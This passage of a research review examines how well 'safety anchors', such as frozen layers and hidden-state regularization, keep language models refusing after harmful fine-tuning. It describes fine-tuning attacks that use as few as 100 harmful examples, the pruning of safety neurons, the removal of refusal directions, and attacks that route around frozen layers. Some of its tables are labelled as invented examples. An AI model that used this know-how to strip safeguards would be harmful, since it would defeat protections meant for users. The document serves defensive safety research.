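| Beat a matched null | Plain shrinkage worked as well as projection against two adaptive attacks |
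| Give the defender something to observe | A detector flagged only 3 of the 14 attacks that defeated the repair |

The last check, which goes beyond durability, is whether the provider can tell when a customer's data contains more harmful examples than the anchor can withstand. An anchor may work without any alarm, but one that holds only up to ten or so harmful examples needs an alarm. A warning sign that appears only in unusual attacks, as with the detector in the table, isn't enough.

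These checks take few resources, but they aren't a complete test. An anchor could pass all five even if the attacker tried only one learning rate and stopped after three training passes. The checks don't specify how hard the evaluator should search, how many seeds to run or how capable the attacked model must remain, so they work best alongside a full threat model.

### Attackers with no budget limit

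An evaluation can also be too harsh. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defense can only make the attack more burdensome. If a test sets no limit on the attacker, every anchor fails, and the test can't distinguish useful anchors from worthless ones.

This excuse doesn't apply to the failures after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. A set that small can hardly teach a model to answer a wide range of unrelated requests, so the attack must mostly have uncovered abilities the model already had. The excuse becomes more plausible as the training data grows and starts to contain the knowledge the attacker wants.

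A better measure than eventual failure is cost relative to the undefended reference. Let $B$ be the smallest budget with which the best attack found makes the model unacceptably harmful while keeping the required capability. The anchor's benefit is then

$$R = \frac{B_{\text{anchored}}}{B_{\text{reference}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the anchor adds nothing. If the anchored model never fails within the tested budget, the evaluator can report only a lower bound on the ratio. The ratio for the freeze on Llama-3.1-8B is above 2, counted in harmful examples. The DETER study used a similar ratio, counted in tokens.

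Casper and colleagues count tokens, steps, computing power and human effort as different ways to measure an attack. The choice of unit matters because a defense may force an attacker to use more of one without using more of the others. For a customer who has to get past a data filter, harmful examples are probably the scarce resource. An attacker with an open-weight model may care more about computing power, and it's unclear how hard it would be for them to find the data.

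A test should report the absolute cost of an attack as well as the ratio. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack costs 20 cents without a defense, a hundredfold increase raises the cost to only $20. Unlike a developer who releases weights, a provider can cap the number of examples and jobs, so an anchor with a modest ratio may be enough if the cap is below the point where it fails.

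### An invented example

Suppose a provider compares freezing the lower half of a model's layers with freezing the upper half. The customer knows about the freeze, controls the data and the number of passes, and may run 40 jobs for each dose. The attacked model must keep at least 90% of its general accuracy. Every number in this table is invented.

| Measurement (invented) | No anchor | Anchor | Matched freeze |
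|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers before any attack | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe answers, 10 harmful examples, fixed recipe, average of 5 seeds | 80% | 5% | 48% |
| Same attack, worst of the 5 seeds | 86% | 19% | 63% |
| Unsafe answers, 10 harmful examples, worst of 40 jobs | 90% | 34% | 78% |
| Unsafe answers, 100 harmful examples, worst of 40 jobs | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Fewest harmful examples that make half the answers unsafe | 5 | 40 | 8 |
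| Harmless prompts refused after ordinary fine-tuning | 4% | 17% | 5% |
| Improvement on the customer's task, relative to no anchor | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| Frozen weights that changed | n/a | 0 | 0 |

In the full table, the anchor raises the number of harmful examples an attacker needs from 5 to 40, so it would not stop an attacker who can collect 40. Most of the increase comes from the position of the frozen layers, since the matched freeze raises the number only to 8. A provider might still use the anchor to protect against accidental contamination, if its customers can tolerate more refusals of harmless prompts.

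If the provider published only the first two rows, the anchor would look like a near-complete success, cutting unsafe answers from 80% to 5%. The row for 100 examples alone would make it look worthless. Only the row with the fewest harmful examples shows where the anchor goes from working to failing.

Leaving out a column can mislead readers just as much. Without the matched-freeze column, they would credit the location with the whole 75-point reduction in the second row, although freezing the other half of the model gives 32 points of that reduction. The 34% in the fourth row would look like a failure if the table didn't also show that the same search made 90% of the undefended model's answers unsafe.

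The last three rows contain no attack results, but they also affect the verdict. Without the row on harmless prompts, the table would omit the anchor's main drawback for customers. If nobody had checked the frozen weights, the 88% at 100 examples might be due to a programming error that let the lower layers train.

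## When a broken anchor is evidence about where safety is located

An attack can get past an anchor for at least five reasons other than safety being located elsewhere in the model. The designer may have protected only part of the right region. The region may have been right, but the model may have learned a pathway around it during training. Refusal may have come to depend on other parts of the model during training. The anchor may have failed to keep the region from changing. Or the attack may have damaged the model so badly that it can't write a coherent answer.

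All six explanations predict few refusals after a large attack. Their predictions differ more for a matched freeze, for attacks with few harmful examples, and for patching, in which researchers insert the clean model's activations at one layer of the attacked model and check whether refusal returns.

| Explanation | Matched freeze | Low doses | Patching after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong region | Works as well as the located freeze | Neither freeze helps, or both help equally | Refusal returns at the same layer as without a freeze |
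| Right region, but incomplete | Works less well | Located freeze helps, and a larger one helps more | Refusal returns just outside the frozen layers |
| Alternative pathway | Works less well, until both fail | Located freeze holds, then fails as the dose grows | Refusal returns only well outside the frozen layers |
| Refusal moved during training | Works less well at first | Located freeze holds at first, and updating the region helps | The layer where refusal returns shifts during training, even without a freeze |
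| Anchor did not bind | May work better, if it does bind | Located freeze doesn't help | Clean activations change the answer even at "frozen" layers |
| Model damaged | Allows similar damage | Little damage, so refusals remain | Coherent refusals return only near the last layer |

In Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments, the frozen layers did not change and nearly all the answers were coherent, so neither a loose anchor nor a broken model explains the results. The other four explanations are harder to tell apart. For instance, an alternative pathway right next to the frozen layers looks much like an incomplete region.

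Saying that refusal is located in a region can mean that the model's existing refusals depend on that region or, more strongly, that training can't produce harmful answers without changing it. If an attack succeeds while the region stays fixed, the stronger claim is false. Whether the attack's success is also evidence against the weaker claim depends on how likely the attack was to succeed even if that claim were true.

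### A likelihood example

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds that a location is right:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{right location})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{wrong location})}$$

Suppose an anchor fails after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with probability 0.95, whether or not the location is right. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 1, so the failure should not change anyone's odds that the location is right.

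Suppose the anchor holds at five harmful examples while a matched freeze fails. If this result has probability 0.8 when the location is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a 50% probability that the location is right to about 89%. Any other outcome counts against the location. Its probability is 0.2 if the location is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, so it lowers the 50% to about 18%.

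The low-dose results on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B were favorable. On Yi-1.5-9B, both freezes held, which is about as likely if the location is wrong as if it is right.

The figure of 0.1 is the most open to dispute. The located freeze in these experiments always starts at the first layer, and training only the first four layers was enough to break all six models. Freezing the lower half of a model might therefore help at low doses even if refusal depended mainly on some other part. If a wrong location had a 0.4 probability of producing the favorable result, the ratio would be only 2. Freezing only the first few layers would be a useful extra control, because it would show how much of the benefit comes from blocking the easy attack on those layers.

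### Restoring refusal one layer at a time

Patching gives more direct evidence, because it shows where an attack did its damage. Lee and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples and keep the clean original.
2. Give both models the same harmful prompt. At one chosen layer, overwrite the attacked model's activations for every token with the clean model's.
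3. Let the attacked model's remaining layers process these activations and choose the next token. Add that token to both models' text and patch again, until the answer is complete.
4. Count the refusals over a set of prompts, then repeat the procedure at other layers.

The attacked model's refusal rate should be lowest with no patch and highest with a patch at the last layer, since hardly any of the attacked model's own computation then remains. The transition depth is the earliest layer at which a patch brings the refusal rate to half of that highest rate.

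After an unrestricted attack on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples, refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. The refusal rate was 0–5% with the patch at layer 12, 77–91% at layer 15 and 90–93% at layer 18. The transition depth was 15 in all three runs, although a separate set of runs had averaged 17. With the patch at layer 15, the model usually refuses even though layers 16 to 31 still contain all the attacker's changes. Those changes are therefore not enough to remove refusal by themselves, though they may contribute when the lower layers are also damaged.

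At layer 18, inserting clean activations from the matching prompt restored refusal to 90–95%, those from another harmful prompt to 47–55%, and those from a harmless prompt to at most 7%. The content of the activations therefore matters, and the model isn't refusing simply because foreign activations confuse it. At layer 27, activations from another harmful prompt worked about as well as those from the matching one. By that depth, the activations may carry a general tendency to refuse that depends little on the particular request.

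### Where the damage went after a freeze

The researchers then froze more and more of Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the attack each time, and measured the transition depth again.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

The freeze accounts for part of this pattern. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the clean and attacked models are identical up to layer 17, so inserting clean activations there changes nothing, and the transition depth must be at least 18. But the freeze doesn't require the transition depth to jump to 27 or 28, or to stay at 15 when only layers 0 to 5 are frozen. In that last run the attacker could train any of 26 layers, and the damage still appeared at the same depth as before, which is hard to explain if the measurement had picked an arbitrary place.

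The best evidence for an alternative pathway comes from patching both attacked models at layer 24. After the unrestricted attack, the patched model refuses 93–96% of harmful prompts, even though layers 25 to 31 keep the attacker's changes. After the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the same patch restores almost no refusals. The restricted attack must have changed layers 25 to 31 in some way that the unrestricted attack did not. The changes could be of a new kind, or they could just be larger, since training moved each free layer further when fewer layers were free.

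Patching in the opposite direction gave a similar result. Inserting activations from the model produced by the restricted attack into the clean model at layer 28 cut refusal from 93–95% to zero. Inserting activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 78–85%.

On the other five models, the researchers measured the transition depth after only one freeze each.

| Model | Frozen layers | Transition depth, no freeze | Transition depth, with freeze |
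|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 |

The evidence for relocation is weaker here. On Tulu, the transition moved to layer 17, but the freeze alone would have forced it to at least layer 16. On OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the transition was already outside the layers that the researchers later froze in some runs without a freeze. An incomplete frozen region would explain these results about as well as an alternative pathway would.

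If an anchor breaks only because it is incomplete, freezing more of the model should fix it. This largely worked on the two OLMo models, which kept most of their refusals when the attacker could train only the last layer. On the other four models, training that layer alone still removed nearly all refusals, so freezing a slightly larger region would not have been enough.

Anchors on early output tokens can be incomplete in a similar way, because a model that starts to refuse may still go on to comply. After harmful fine-tuning, a code model in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal on each of 32 test requests, but it went on to write harmful content for 22 of them.

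The patching evidence has several limits. Only Llama-3.1-8B has the full series of freezes. All the attacks used ordinary supervised training on one harmful dataset, with at most 100 examples, so a different training objective might cause damage elsewhere. A patch also replaces the combined result of every layer up to that point, so it shows the depth by which the important damage is complete but not which layers caused it.

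Other ways of locating refusal gave different answers. Lee and colleagues looked for the last layer that adds to the clean model's refusal direction, a direction in its activations that distinguishes prompts it refuses from prompts it answers. This layer was above the transition depth on two models and below it on two. When they raised the dose from 50 to 100, the bulk of the weight changes moved to deeper layers on all four models they checked, but the average transition depth stayed the same. The region protected by freezing layers would therefore depend on which measure was used to choose them.

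### Grafting weights from a restricted attack

Patching swaps activations, so it doesn't show which weights carry an alternative pathway. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, tested that by moving weights between models. They attacked two multilingual models with 100 harmful examples and scored each weight by

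$$\left|(\theta_{\text{attacked}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_{\text{clean}}} \mathcal{L}(x)\right|$$

averaged over harmful examples $x$. This resembles SNIP, but it uses the change that the attack made to the weight instead of the weight's full size. The researchers selected the top 20% for each of several languages and looked for weights that scored highly in all of them. They then grafted these weights, meaning that they copied the attacked values into the clean model and left everything else alone.

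To look for an alternative pathway, they froze the weights they had found, attacked the model again, rescored the weights and grafted the new set. The table gives the percentage of Qwen-2-7B's answers that two judge models both labeled harmful.

| Model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Weights grafted from the ordinary attack | 31.7 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 23.8 |
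| Weights grafted from the attack with a freeze | 30.5 | 23.2 | 16.2 | 30.8 | 17.5 |

Poppi and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the attack took a new route. The grafting result supports this, because two sets with no weights in common caused about the same amount of harm. The original set was therefore sufficient for harmful answers but not necessary. The lack of overlap between the new weights and the frozen ones doesn't support it, because frozen weights don't change, so they score zero and can't appear in the new set.

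The result doesn't show how compact the new route is. The grafted weights may form a specific pathway, or almost any large sample of a harmful update might do similar damage. Grafting an equal number of randomly chosen free weights would help distinguish between these possibilities.

### Maps that go out of date

A designer normally locates refusal in the clean model, before any fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes which parts of the model do the work, the anchor may end up protecting a region that no longer matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured such changes on tasks like arithmetic, sentiment classification and choosing the right pronoun. For each task they looked for a circuit, the set of connections between weight matrices that has the most effect on the answer. If $I_e$ is the effect of connection $e$, the distance between the circuits before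 and after training is

$$\sum_e \left| I_e^{\text{before}} - I_e^{\text{after}} \right|$$

Circuits shifted a good deal during ordinary fine-tuning, even on tasks the model could already do well. The parts in the attention layers shifted more than those in the feed-forward layers. Qi, Wu and colleagues found many of the weights most important for safety in attention matrices, so refusal may shift easily too, but the circuit study did not measure refusal.

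Chen and colleagues also tested whether the original map helped in choosing which components to train. They trained only the 800 components that the circuit method had selected, froze the rest, and then repeated the test with 800 random components. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Choosing components from a map made after training worked much better. In a separate test on unlearning, where the goal is to make a model forget something, the located components scored 0.736 for forgetting biology facts and random ones scored 0.716. For forgetting how to continue a repeated pattern, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

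These experiments train the located part and freeze everything else, the reverse of what a safety anchor does, so they are only indirect evidence about anchors. They do suggest locating refusal after a simulated attack instead of in the clean model. Lee and colleagues had in effect done this by measuring the transition depth on attacked models. The freeze still failed at 100 examples, because the new attack adapted to it and took a different course from the one they had mapped.

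### Models with a known location

In all the experiments so far, researchers could check one localization method only against another, because nobody knows where refusal really is. The same problem came up earlier in work on editing facts in language models. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the layer where causal tracing (a form of patching) locates a fact is not the best layer to edit when changing that fact. So a method can correctly identify where a model computes something without identifying the best place to intervene.

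Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided the problem by choosing the location themselves. They took profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, with personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and trained two language models to memorize them. Training on each group of people could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used several unlearning methods to remove some of the people, and checked whether the methods had altered the right weights. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true location shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from outside it, with 0.5 being chance.

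On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. An "oracle" method, which the researchers had given the true location, scored 0.915, but SimNPO made the model forget almost as well. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on other personal data and questioned them repeatedly, the oracle's model leaked the fewest of the forgotten addresses.

This partly supports localization, because knowing the true location made the result last longer. But it also shows that a method can change a model's behavior as intended while mostly missing the weights responsible. Knowing the location didn't always help, either, since SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone and license numbers.

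Refusal may not behave like a memorized address, because it applies to requests the model has never seen and ordinary safety training doesn't confine it to chosen weights. Boglioni and colleagues caution that even memories may not be very localized in ordinary models. A closer test would train refusals into a known set of weights, then check whether the localization methods find that set and whether freezing it stops a harmful fine-tune.

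### Whether safety has a region of its own

Perhaps the methods disagree because there is no separate safety region to find. Ponkshe and colleagues make this case for linear subspaces, which are sets of directions in the weights or activations. To compare two weight updates, they take the strongest directions of each, as the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and compute

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\left\|Q_1^\top Q_2\right\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

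where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger one, and 0 if the sets are orthogonal.

In models trained specifically on safe answers, the update from safety training overlapped more with the update from math training than with the one from harmful training. If safety had its own subspace, the reverse should hold, because safety training and harmful training would both act on it, in opposite ways, and math training would mostly leave it alone. Activations followed no clearer pattern. Those for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for harmless math problems.

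A related difficulty is that methods that compare harmful and harmless prompts may find where a model recognizes harm rather than where it refuses. Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from a model's activations. The classifiers worked nearly as well on three base models without safety training (0.907–0.944, where 0.5 is chance) as on their safety-trained versions (0.946–0.976). Attacks don't remove this information. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, such classifiers still scored above 0.97 in the late layers of three models that complied with at least 96% of harmful requests. A designer who froze the layers that best separate the prompts might therefore protect the model's ability to recognize harm but not its refusals.

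The evidence on the other side comes from removing directions from a model's activations. When Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, clean models went from refusing 92–99% of harmful prompts to refusing 2–6%. Removing a random direction had no effect. These findings are compatible with the results on subspaces, which compare the strongest directions in an update or a set of activations. A direction can be too weak to appear among them and still determine whether the model refuses.

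Removing neurons, the individual units within a layer, can have a similar effect. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) report that pruning the neurons most involved in safety led a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give unsafe answers to 89% of harmful requests. They treat the concentration of safety in these neurons as a weakness and try to spread refusal over more of the model. Their method trains a classifier at each layer to find the 5% of neurons that best indicate a harmful prompt, switches those neurons off, and trains the model to refuse without them. It repeats the search every 200 steps to switch off any neurons that have taken over this role. After this training, the pruning attack succeeded on 4% of requests.

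When Gao and colleagues chose the neurons once and never updated the list, the attack success rate was 29%. They conclude that the list becomes outdated as training proceeds, which fits the finding that circuits shift. But their training is designed to move refusal into new neurons, so the list would become outdated faster than in ordinary fine-tuning.

Coalson and Hong (2026) do something similar with directions in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They note that refusal seems to involve several features of the activations, yet removing a single direction is often enough to disable it. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it, retrains the model to refuse, and repeats this with all the earlier directions removed. After this training, six kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded 1.6% of the time on average.

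If either method does create several independent ways to refuse, an anchor on one of them would protect only part of the model's safety. The extra ways to refuse may not survive harmful fine-tuning, however, because it follows the gradient through the whole model and can weaken all of them at once. The main experiments in these two papers instead use pruning and jailbreak prompts, which suppress particular neurons or features.

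### Anchors that hold

An anchor that survives an attack doesn't prove that its designers found where safety is located. The clearest example is Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which keeps the final hidden state nearly fixed on a few dangerous questions. SBR worked in tests where the other defenses failed, but its designers never searched for where refusal is located. They chose the final hidden state because every answer has to pass through it. Answers about film reviews or arithmetic pass through it too, so by that reasoning all of the model's behaviors are located there.

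Patching and SBR also point to different layers of the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B, inserting clean activations restores refusal from about layer 15 on, but SBR's penalty gave little protection at any layer before the last. The results are compatible because patching locates the depth by which an attack has disrupted refusal, while SBR's layer comparison shows where a constraint can no longer be undone by later layers. The SBR result may matter more to a designer who wants a durable anchor.

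In terms of the likelihood example, SBR's success would be about as probable if refusal depended mainly on layer 15 as if it depended on the last layer. Rehearsing refusals could also produce the same success. The SafeHold defense in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* relies partly on rehearsal and does not target a specific region inside the model. It keeps the probabilities of the first output token close to the original model's on eight trusted questions and trains the model on complete refusals. SafeHold lowered attack success rates by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning.

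To separate these explanations, one could use SBR's penalty to preserve a behavior unrelated to safety, such as answering in French, while training the model to answer in English. If that behavior survived as well as refusals do, SBR's success would reflect a general property of the final hidden state and would not be evidence about where safety is located in the model.
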